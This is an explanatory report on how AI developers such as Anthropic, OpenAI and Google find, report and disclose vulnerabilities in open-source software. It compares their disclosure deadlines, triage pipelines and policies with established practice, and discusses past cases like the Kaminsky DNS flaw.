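# How AI developers disclose and patch the software flaws their models find, and who holds them to account

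## What is a disclosure policy, and why does AI put it under strain?

A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's written statement of whom it tells when it learns of a security flaw in software, and how long it waits before publishing the details. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that an attacker can use to make software do something it should prevent, such as handing over another person's data or running the attacker's own commands. The people who maintain the software need a description of the flaw to fix it, but attackers can use the same description to break in.

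Many policies follow some form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The discoverer tells the people responsible for the software in private, and goes public after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Companies that build AI models have recently had to write policies of their own, because their models find flaws in other people's software in large numbers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, counts 5,087 flaws that it had disclosed to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read and reuse.)

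### The life of a flaw

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treats disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with what they know and who else needs to know it. The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The maintainer, which CERT/CC calls the vendor, is the person or group responsible for the software, often a volunteer in open-source projects. Distributors, such as the makers of Linux systems, bundle the maintainer's code into larger packages. Operators run the software and have to install any fix. An external coordinator, often a national cyber agency, can help when a maintainer does not answer or when many parties must act together. Attackers take no part in the process, but they are the reason it has secrecy and a timetable.

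Suppose a finder discovers that the login page of an open-source web program passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database, so an attacker can type database commands instead of a password. Engineers call this SQL injection. If the flaw becomes known or someone attacks it before a fix exists, it is a zero-day.

The finder sends the maintainer a private report with the steps that trigger the flaw. The report often includes an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to attack. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to reply within a day or two, before assessing the report.

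Maintainers then triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, tells maintainers to work out what the weakness is, who can trigger it and from where, what an attacker would gain, and which versions have it. Some reports describe intended behaviour or a bug that doesn't affect security. Maintainers should run a reporter's exploit only in an isolated environment, because it is a stranger's program and their own machines hold passwords and keys that an attacker could use to tamper with the software for every user.

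A confirmed flaw needs a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. The maintainer writes the patch in a private copy of the project, since a public change titled "fix SQL injection in login handler" would disclose the flaw. But few people can review a private patch, and OpenSSF warns that it may fail to remove the flaw or may break something else.

If large service providers depend on the program, the maintainer may tell them and the distributors early under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. These notices go out 1 to 30 working days before publication, according to OpenSSF. Providers can use that time to prepare, so they can patch quickly once the flaw is public. But an embargo also means that more people might leak the flaw, and it gives attackers more time to find it independently.

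On the chosen day, the maintainer releases the fixed version and then publishes an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and the one to install. The PHP Foundation wants the advisory to follow the release within minutes or hours, not days. Attackers can compare the new release with the old one to see what changed, so without an advisory they can learn of the flaw while users have no reason to hurry to update. The patch protects a system only after its operator installs it.

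### CVE records, severity scores and GitHub advisories

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a public record with a unique number, so that organisations discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme with US government money, and bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the funding was about to expire, The Record reported, but the government then extended the contract. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the total at 327,000 records in spring 2026, with 50,000 to 70,000 new ones expected that year.

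The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity on a scale up to 10. For current versions, NIST, the US standards institute, lists scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. A flaw that any anonymous visitor can trigger scores higher than the same flaw behind an administrator's login. Some disclosure deadlines depend on these labels, so it matters who assigns them. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record for its National Vulnerability Database, after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the numbering authority has already supplied one, The Hacker News (2026) reported, so many records carry a rating that no second party has checked.

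GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, publishes advisories in a format that other software reads automatically. Composer, the tool that PHP projects use to fetch their components, by default leaves out any version listed in a published advisory. Errors in advisories therefore spread automatically too. In April 2026 GitHub widened the version ranges in an advisory for the testing tool PHPUnit, which overnight blocked installation of every older version, including a whole series that had never had the flaw. A request for a CVE number through GitHub can take weeks, and the PHP Foundation tells maintainers never to hold back a fix while they wait.

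### Secrecy, full disclosure and the 90-day compromise

People have long disagreed about how long a flaw should stay private. In the early years of computer networks, secrecy was normal. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) recalled that CERT, founded in 1988, verified reports, alerted vendors and published only once a fix existed. Vendors had no reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who spoke out, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything to everyone at once, often on the mailing list Bugtraq, so that public pressure would force vendors to fix the flaws.

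Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called full disclosure "information anarchy" in 2001. He pointed to malicious programs such as Code Red that appeared after researchers had demonstrated the flaws behind them. Supporters of full disclosure replied that the researcher is often not the first to find a flaw, and that attackers sometimes share one for months or years before the vendor hears of it.

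Schneier described the dispute with a graph of danger against time. Danger rises when someone discovers a flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can run. It falls after the vendor releases a patch, but never to zero, because many machines stay unpatched. He called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Both camps wanted to reduce it but disagreed about whether limiting knowledge of the flaw or forcing a quick patch would shrink it more. Schneier favoured publishing flaws after giving the vendor a few weeks' notice, and he condemned the release of easy-to-use attack tools.

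A fixed deadline is a compromise between the camps. It gives the maintainer time to work in private, but the flaw will become public even if the maintainer delays. CERT/CC adopted such a rule in October 2000. Shawn Hernan's *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000) announced that flaws would be published 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with room for exceptions. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws in widely used software. Google complained that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to put off repairs, sometimes for years, while criminals rediscovered the same flaws.

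The 90-day deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that has hunted for flaws in popular software since 2014. Google (2015) extended the team's rule to the rest of the company and called it middle-of-the-road compared with the deadlines at CERT/CC (45 days), Yahoo (90 days) and the Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme (120 days). Google showed that most vendors could meet the deadline, but did not calculate whether 90 days was the length that best protected users.

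Vendors objected once the rule began to affect them. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported that Google published flaws in Microsoft software on 11 January 2015, two days before Microsoft's patch. Critics argued that repairs deep inside a program can be complicated, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015). Google responded by adding a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team now also waits 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details, so that operators can install it. If a vendor patches on day 47, Google publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Google publishes them that day unless a grace period applies.

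Google Project Zero (2019) defends deadlines with its own records. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date, an arrangement for which the team reserves the term CVD, and many fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, only 95 of the 2,131 flaws handled under its deadline had gone public without a patch. These figures have no control group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

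Project Zero thinks publishing an unpatched flaw adds little danger for users, because turning one of its reports into a reliable attack takes substantial further work, and attackers capable of that work could usually find other flaws themselves. This argument holds only while writing exploits takes a lot of work.

### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw

Deadlines are simplest with one finder and one maintainer, but in early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw that affected dozens of vendors. It was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of machines. An attacker could feed a DNS server forged answers and send everyone who relied on that server to a false site. A forged answer had to carry the right identification number, one of 65,536, and Kaminsky had found a way to keep guessing without the usual wait. The interim fix also sent each query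 from a random port, which multiplied the possible combinations by about 16,000, to roughly a billion.

Kaminsky and a small group met at Microsoft on 31 March. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors over encrypted channels, according to the timeline in Sid Faber's *Responsible Disclosure* (2008). The patches came out together on 8 July. Securosis noted that day, in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (2008), that the fix, unusually, did not immediately reveal the flaw. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his conference talk in early August.

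The details came out on 21 July, 13 days after the patches, when the researcher Halvar Flake posted a guess and someone at the firm Matasano Security published a correction. An exploit was public by 23 July, and there were confirmed attacks by 30 July. Another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had already found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement, knowing only that there was something to find, as Thomas Claburn (2008) reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*.

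Patching was far from complete when the details leaked. Among the home users' machines that Faber tracked, 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% still were after the first weekend. In a separate sample of servers, a quarter were still vulnerable after a month. Faber judged that the 14 weeks of private work had added minimal risk and that the leak had brought attacks before the rollout was finished. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier was surprised that so many people had kept the secret for so long. Katie Moussouris, who helped Kaminsky gather the parties, sees the same elements in the October 2026 disclosure of PHP flaws (*PHP2Shell*, 2026).

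### When an AI developer is the finder

Disclosure is outbound when AI developers report flaws in other people's software, as in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), and inbound when outsiders report flaws in the developers' own systems. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers outbound reports, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers inbound ones. The following sections deal mostly with outbound disclosure, in which the AI developer decides whom to tell and when.

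Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that AI has broken two assumptions behind older disclosure policies. The first is that fixes move at human speed, but models can now help write them. The second is that nobody else will soon find the same flaw, but if one model can find it, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic is therefore cutting its own 90-day window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from January 2027.

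The second assumption was never as firm as Anthropic makes it sound. Google was already arguing for deadlines in 2010, saying that criminals rediscovered flaws vendors had left open. The 90-day window depended only on most flaws staying private for about three months. Anthropic says it sees rediscovery becoming more common but gives no rate.

A model that drafts a patch speeds up only one stage of the repair. Someone still has to confirm the report, test the change and get operators to install it. Slow repair is a reason to give maintainers more time before a flaw is made public, but the chance that someone else will soon find the same flaw is a reason to give them less. Anthropic's November dashboard listed 5,087 flaws, and the company knew of patches for 629 of them. Some of the others may have been recent reports that maintainers had barely started on.

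## How do AI developers' programmes get from a suspected flaw to a report?

The 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 came from a much larger set of candidates. Its models had produced 37,966 by then, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, according to Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone has reviewed it. Someone has to triage the candidates, and the programmes differ mainly in whether the developer pays for that work or leaves it to the maintainer.

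### The main programmes

Anthropic runs two efforts and reports on both under the name Project Glasswing. One is the partnership itself, which began in April 2026 and gives other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic held back from general release because attackers could misuse it. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and invited more than 40 organisations besides the launch partners to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. A partner that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without contacting an outside maintainer.

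Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners counted more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Most of that total comes from the partners' own unpublished tallies. Mozilla's share is more reliable because it consists of fixed flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

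Since August, business customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, have been able to run scans with the newer Mythos 5. They get findings and suggested patches but can't prompt the model themselves, and a person must approve each patch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

Separately, Anthropic scans open-source software itself. In February, Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) reported more than 500 flaws found with the model Opus 4.6. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview for this work the same month and had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. The dashboard's figures come from these scans, not from the partners.

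OpenAI introduced an agent called Aardvark in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. It reads a project's code, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and drafts a patch. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a broader programme for finding and fixing flaws with its most capable models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 34 confirmed flaws in the operating system FreeBSD and five exploitable ones in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the Linux kernel, the model flagged hundreds of issues and produced working demonstrations for 32 of them. OpenAI also reported a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox withdrew. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched the Patch the Planet programme, the part of Daybreak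 that works directly with open-source maintainers.

Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, is an agent that searches for software flaws. An expert reviews its findings before Google reports them. In 2024 Big Sleep found a memory error in the database engine SQLite, whose developers fixed it before it reached an official release. CodeMender, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2025, drafts and tests patches, and researchers review them before offering them to a project. In its first six months it contributed 72 fixes to open-source software.

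### Anthropic's pipeline, step by step

Anthropic has described its process in the most detail. It starts with a harness, a program that runs the model on a task and passes its output along. Within the harness, Claude maps the code, starts copies of itself to search different parts, then sorts and writes up what they find. Another tool works out where an attacker could reach the software, so the search can begin there. In Anthropic's commercial scanner, Claude also tries to disprove each result before a person sees it.

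The model writes an exploit for some findings. Mythos Preview wrote one for wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The exploit let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine to a visitor.

Anthropic then sends the candidate to one of six outside security firms it has engaged, though in May its own staff still handled a small number. The firm first tries to reproduce the crash or break-in by following the steps. This removes candidates in which the model misread the code. A flaw that can be reproduced may still not matter, because the crash may be in a part of the program that no attacker can reach.

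The firm therefore rates the severity again. Claude's original rating stays on record beside the firm's, and the maintainer may later add another. The three ratings can differ a lot because severity depends on how people use the software as well as on the code. A bug triggered by a malicious file can be serious in a library that opens files from strangers, but may be harmless in a tool that reads only its owner's settings.

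Someone also has to check whether a fix already exists. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), security researcher Patrick Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The check may have missed those patches, or maintainers may have made them while the reports waited in the queue. Garrity expects more such cases as unreported findings age.

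If the flaw is real and still open, the maintainer gets a detailed report. Anthropic's policy is to say in the report that an AI system found the flaw. The report also includes any possible patch the tools have produced, labelled with its origin, and Anthropic offers to help make it fit for release. Before sending a large batch to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer. By May, several maintainers had told the company that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

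Flaws can wait a long time to be reported after a firm has confirmed them. In May, Anthropic had yet to pass on 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings of all severities, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. The confirmed total includes duplicates of known flaws, so the backlog is smaller than the difference of about 4,100. But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

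### The May 2026 funnel

The most complete set of figures dates from 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by Claude | 6,202 | 26.9% of candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28.2% of those rated high or critical |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |

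Claude was much better at spotting flaws than at judging how serious they were. Of the 1,752 findings that people checked, 165 were not real flaws, and another 493 were real but less serious than Claude had judged.

From these numbers Anthropic projected that the scans had already turned up nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code. The calculation multiplies all 6,202 findings that Claude rated high or critical by the share that held up:

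6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

People had confirmed only 1,094 of the estimated 3,900 or so flaws. The rest of the estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate. If the checked findings were a random sample, chance would move the estimate by only about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic, which gives priority to the most serious findings, did not explain how it chose the ones to check. If the clearest cases were checked first, a smaller share of the rest would be confirmed. At half the rate, the total would be about 2,480. The estimate also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that Claude rated medium or low, some of which may be more serious than their ratings.

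Later data support part of the assumption. Between May and November, the number of findings the firms had reviewed grew from 1,900 to 6,376, and the share they confirmed as real rose slightly, from 90.8% to 94.2%. These figures cover all severities, and the November ones include newer models. They suggest that Anthropic had not used up its good candidates early, but they don't show whether the severity ratings stayed as accurate.

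Maintainers seem to agree with Claude's high and critical ratings less often than the firms do. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Even if Claude had also rated all of that 51.3% high or critical, maintainers would have upheld only 56% of its high and critical ratings, compared with 62.4% for the firms. Maintainers had rated only some of the findings, often in a published advisory, so their sample differs from the firms'. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they also have some reason to play down its flaws.

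The word "real" also covers findings that give maintainers nothing new to fix. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm confirms the bug, even when someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it because it falls outside the attacks the project tries to prevent. Maintainers still spend time on these reports. In one early case, Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Garrity recounts that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted one as a vulnerability. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five findings are too few to give a rate, but they show how much one project's experience can differ from the average.

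Anthropic chose the projects, hired the firms that checked the findings and published the results. Many of the flaws it has made public are memory errors, which are fairly easy to confirm because they often cause a visible crash. Success with these may not carry over to flaws such as a missing permission check, where a reviewer has to know what the software is supposed to allow. The figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed, since nobody has a full list for any of these projects. They also don't measure how many flaws skilled people or older tools would have found in the same code for the same money. Anthropic treats the true-positive count as only one indication of impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

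### Starting with the maintainer

In Patch the Planet, security engineers ask a project's maintainers what help they want before looking for flaws. That help might be checking suspected flaws, writing patches or improving the project's automated tests. The first participants included curl and the programming languages Go and Python. Techzine found curl's presence notable because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had been a prominent critic of the flood of AI-written reports.

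Trail of Bits assigned engineers to work full-time with OpenAI's models across 19 projects. One of their systems uses old CVE records to extract the pattern behind a past flaw, then searches other code for the same mistake. Other AI agents discard likely false alarms and duplicates before an engineer tries to confirm the remaining matches. Another method feeds identical input to several programs that follow the same technical standard. If one responds differently, it may have a bug. The models wrote the connecting code for these tests in days, work that had usually taken weeks or months.

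An engineer reviews every finding before the maintainer sees it. Engineers reproduce the evidence, compare it with the project's own documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They also write patches in the form the project prefers. The maintainers decide what to merge and how to disclose the flaws. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, and the security firm Calif help with triage, disclosure and further searches.

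Anthropic's outside firms do much of the same checking. But engineers who talk to a project's maintainers before they begin know which attacks matter to the project, so they should send fewer reports that are technically correct but useless to the maintainers. Talking to maintainers first takes more time per project, which is probably one reason OpenAI started with 19 projects when Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000.

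It is hard to tell from OpenAI's figures whether the approach produces better reports. The company counted "hundreds of security issues" and dozens of merged patches in June, but did not say how many candidates the engineers rejected. It says that frontier models produce many false positives, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's 90.6%. Both may be right, since Anthropic's rate covers a different model and only findings that Anthropic had selected for checking.

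Some maintainers now run the scans themselves. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, first received Mythos scans of two of them from Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. The results were specific and well reasoned enough to be useful, according to Apache's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. Apache has since begun scanning its own code, with a donation from Anthropic. People who know the projects then sort the results, but they have to find the time to do it.

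### Reports that no person has checked

The outside firms did not review most of the findings that Anthropic has sent to maintainers. By 22 May it had reported 467 findings after human review and 1,129 without it. By November the figures were 1,862 and 3,225, so unreviewed findings made up 63% of the total. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, under which each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed.

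The explanation given in May was that maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Some prefer to get everything at once and sort it themselves, particularly if a working exploit lets them confirm a flaw quickly. Claude rated only 175 of the 1,129 findings as high or critical, so sending them raw mostly spared the firms from checking minor flaws.

Anthropic's explanation has since become less clear. The May version of its dashboard labelled these findings as reported directly to maintainers "at their request". In the November version, Anthropic dropped those words from the label and wrote that direct reporting "also" happens when maintainers ask for it. The new wording could also cover unreviewed reports that nobody requested, and Anthropic gives no separate count of those.

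Skipping review burdens the people who receive the reports. Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of findings sent directly, fell between October and November. Anthropic explained that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had withdrawn some. Maintainers had therefore received reports of the same bug more than once.

In October 2026 Anthropic turned the practice of sending reports without human review into an opt-in service called OSS Scanner. By then Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws, and people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join get a free scan and a set of reports written by the model. Further scans then look for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed.

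A project's core maintainers have to apply for Anthropic's scanner, and Anthropic favours established projects that many others depend on. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* warns that the service suits only teams that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity. Maintainers can tell the scanner which parts to test, which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want. Patch the Planet's engineers settle these and other questions in conversation. A project can pause the reports or leave, and the usual 90-day deadline applies to a finding only if Anthropic later validates it.

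Anthropic tested an early version of its security scans by having professional security testers assess 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. The testers judged that 85 met the company's standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). About one in eight would therefore have given the maintainer nothing new to fix. Anthropic concedes that the reports can also overstate severity or be wrong about what a project regards as an attack.

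Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He now rates Anthropic's reports, even the unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. The most useful ones include a real exploit, which lets an engineer verify the flaw right away.

The curl project joined the programme at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Each had its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. The scanner had rated one medium severity and the other 44 low. Anthropic's test had covered only high and critical findings, so curl could infer little from it about how many of the 45 were real.

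Stenberg said 45 in one go was a lot, but noted that curl had asked for them. Stenberg thought that without the scan, other people with capable models would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the project had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about it two weeks later.

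## What do the developers' written policies commit them to?

The 45 flaws that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl have no publication deadline unless Anthropic later validates them. Each developer has a written policy for flaws in other people's software once a person has confirmed them. It covers how long the maintainer has before publication, what happens if nobody replies, and how much the developer will publish.

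Anthropic's policy has two versions. Reports sent before 1 January 2027 keep the 90-day deadline, and reports sent from then on have the shorter windows. OpenAI's policy, published in September 2025, sets no deadlines. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is a template that any finder may copy. It draws on the policies of CERT/CC, Google, Facebook and other established programmes, so it is a useful comparison for the AI developers' terms.

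Google's Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026. Under the new rule, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, the team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X started at 90, drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over extensions or over whether a flaw counts as fixed.

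The table gives the terms that will apply in March 2027, with earlier terms in brackets where they differed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 (90 for all) | None | 60 days (90) | 90 days |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing | No set rule | None (14 days) | Up to 14 days for a scheduled fix |
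| Active exploitation | 7 days, plus 7 on request | May publish, no set time | 7 days | 7 days, with a narrow exception |
| No reply | External coordinator after 15 days (30) | May publish or tell authorities | Deadline unchanged | May publish after 35 days |
| Severity dispute | Usually accepts the maintainer's rating | May publish | Severity does not affect the date | May publish at once if the maintainer denies the flaw |
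| Full details after a patch | 30 days later (45) | No set wait | At the deadline (30 days later) | When the patch is out |
| Human review | "Generally" | Every report | No clause | No clause |
| AI label | Yes | Credit to OpenAI's agent | No clause | No clause |
| Pacing | Seeks agreement before large batches | No clause | No clause | No clause |

### Scope and starting date

Anthropic's policy covers flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, or in closed-source software that it has permission to test. It does not cover flaws that partners and customers find using Claude. OpenAI's policy also covers flaws that its staff come across in commercial software the company uses.

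When OpenAI finds a flaw, its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI runs the affected code and brings in the teams concerned. The company can therefore protect itself before other users know about the flaw. Project Zero (2019), by contrast, generally doesn't share unpublished reports with the rest of Google unless the flaw is in a Google product.

The deadlines run from the day the finder sends the report. Google and OpenSSF promise to send it immediately and Anthropic "as soon as possible", but none of them gives a number of days. The confirmed findings still in Anthropic's queue therefore have no deadline yet.

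### Extensions and severity

Anthropic may grant 14 more days if a maintainer asks for them and is making progress. OpenSSF gives extra time only to maintainers who name a release date in advance. Anthropic will agree on a separate timeline with the vendor for repairs that can't be quick, such as those in critical infrastructure or in the standards behind internet protocols. If the same mistake affects many projects, Anthropic aims to reach every maintainer before it publishes, but it doesn't set a number of days for this.

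Anthropic's old terms set a 90-day deadline for every flaw, so disputes over severity rarely changed the date. From January 2027, the deadline is 30 days for a high-severity flaw and 45 for a medium one, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. This defers to the maintainer's knowledge of the software, but it also gives maintainers more time if they understate a flaw's severity.

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack would do, but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Ignoring severity is easier for Project Zero because it reports only serious flaws. Anthropic also reports many minor flaws, and a single short deadline would push maintainers to fix these as urgently as the serious ones.

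### Maintainers who don't reply, or refuse

If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an external coordinator, but it still waits for the normal deadline before publishing. Under OpenSSF's terms, maintainers should reply within 21 days. If by day 35 they haven't engaged and confirmed that they intend to fix the flaw, the finder may publish everything, 55 days before the 90-day deadline.

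OpenAI may publish a flaw whenever it judges that contacting the maintainer would be futile. It may also report the flaw to national cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States, without the maintainer's consent. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen early sharing cause leaks and delay patches.

If a maintainer answers that the report describes no vulnerability, or that no fix is coming, OpenSSF allows immediate publication. Under its earlier terms, Project Zero also published these reports immediately, along with its own assessment. A harmless bug doesn't need to be kept secret, and publication gives a vendor who misjudged a bug a reason to look again. Project Zero reported that vendors assessed its reports much better as a result. Silvanovich doesn't list refusals among the exceptions to the new rule, so these flaws now appear to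 wait for the deadline. Anthropic has no specific rule for refusals.

### Flaws that attackers already use

Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenSSF all cut the deadline to seven days when there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw. Project Zero follows Google's company-wide policy in these cases, and Google concedes that a week may be too short for a patch. A week is usually long enough, though, to warn users to restrict access or switch off a feature.

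Anthropic's short deadline applies even if the maintainer rates the flaw as minor, though Anthropic may add seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix. OpenSSF extends its one-week deadline only when waiting would do users less harm overall, for example because widespread attacks are unlikely, and not just because a maintainer needs more time. OpenAI treats credible evidence of attacks as one of its grounds for publishing but doesn't specify a number of days.

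It isn't always clear when the week begins. OpenSSF counts from the original report, so if attacks start on day 20, the week has already passed. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its week starts with the report or with the first evidence of an attack.

### What comes out after a patch

Two clauses in Anthropic's policy are hard to reconcile. Under one, Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or after a patch is released, "whichever comes first". Under the other, it generally waits after a patch before publishing "full technical details". In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity complained that these statements contradicted each other. Anthropic has since shortened the wait from 45 days to 30 but kept both clauses.

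Anthropic's policy uses the terms "details" and "full technical details" without defining either. Its statements can be reconciled if "details" means a short notice with the affected versions and "full technical details" means an explanation good enough to build an attack from. Without definitions, a maintainer can't tell from the policy what will become public on the day of the patch, or whether Anthropic will publish everything if the deadline passes without a patch.

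Anthropic also does not define when a patch is "available". Open-source projects often publish a code change before they release a version that users can install. Project Zero regards a public code change as roughly equivalent to disclosure, because attackers can read it. If Anthropic starts its 30 days when the code change is published, part of the time meant for installing the patch will pass before users can install it.

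Google Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing a flaw. It has dropped that wait on the grounds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. With a 90-day deadline, a vendor that patches on day 83 now gets a week before publication. OpenSSF allows publication as soon as a fix is out.

### Review, labels and pace

OpenAI makes the firmest promise about human review. Under its policy, a security engineer checks every report from an automated system, and a second engineer checks reports written by an engineer. Anthropic promises only that humans will "generally" review reports, and it has sent most of its reports so far without human review.

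Anthropic's shorter deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. That exclusion appears in the November announcement but not in the policy, and Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to them, as Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. If Anthropic keeps sending most findings unreviewed, the new deadlines will cover a minority of its reports.

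Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the maintainer in the report itself that an AI system found the flaw. On this point, its policy covers only public credit, which goes to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark". Aardvark is the old name of OpenAI's scanning agent.

Only Anthropic promises to seek agreement with the recipient on a pace before it sends a large batch of reports, and it exempts flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Pacing makes a short deadline easier to meet, because each report's deadline is counted from when that report is sent, but it also leaves some findings unreported for longer. Project Zero has no such clause. Its *reporting transparency* page lists 14 reports sent to Apple on 25 August 2026, all about code that handles images and due on 23 November. Apple can assign a team to them, but a project with two volunteers would find 14 reports with one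 deadline much harder to handle.

### A flaw reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose a finder confirms a high-severity flaw in an open-source library and reports it on 1 March 2027. No attacks are known.

| | Anthropic, old terms | Anthropic, new terms | Project Zero | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody replies | Coordinator on 31 March | Coordinator on 16 March | No change | May publish from 5 April |
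| Publication if no patch exists | 30 May | 31 March | 30 April | 1 June |
| With the normal extension | 13 June | 14 April | None | Mid-June |
| Full details if a patch ships on 11 March | 25 April | 10 April | 30 April | From 11 March |

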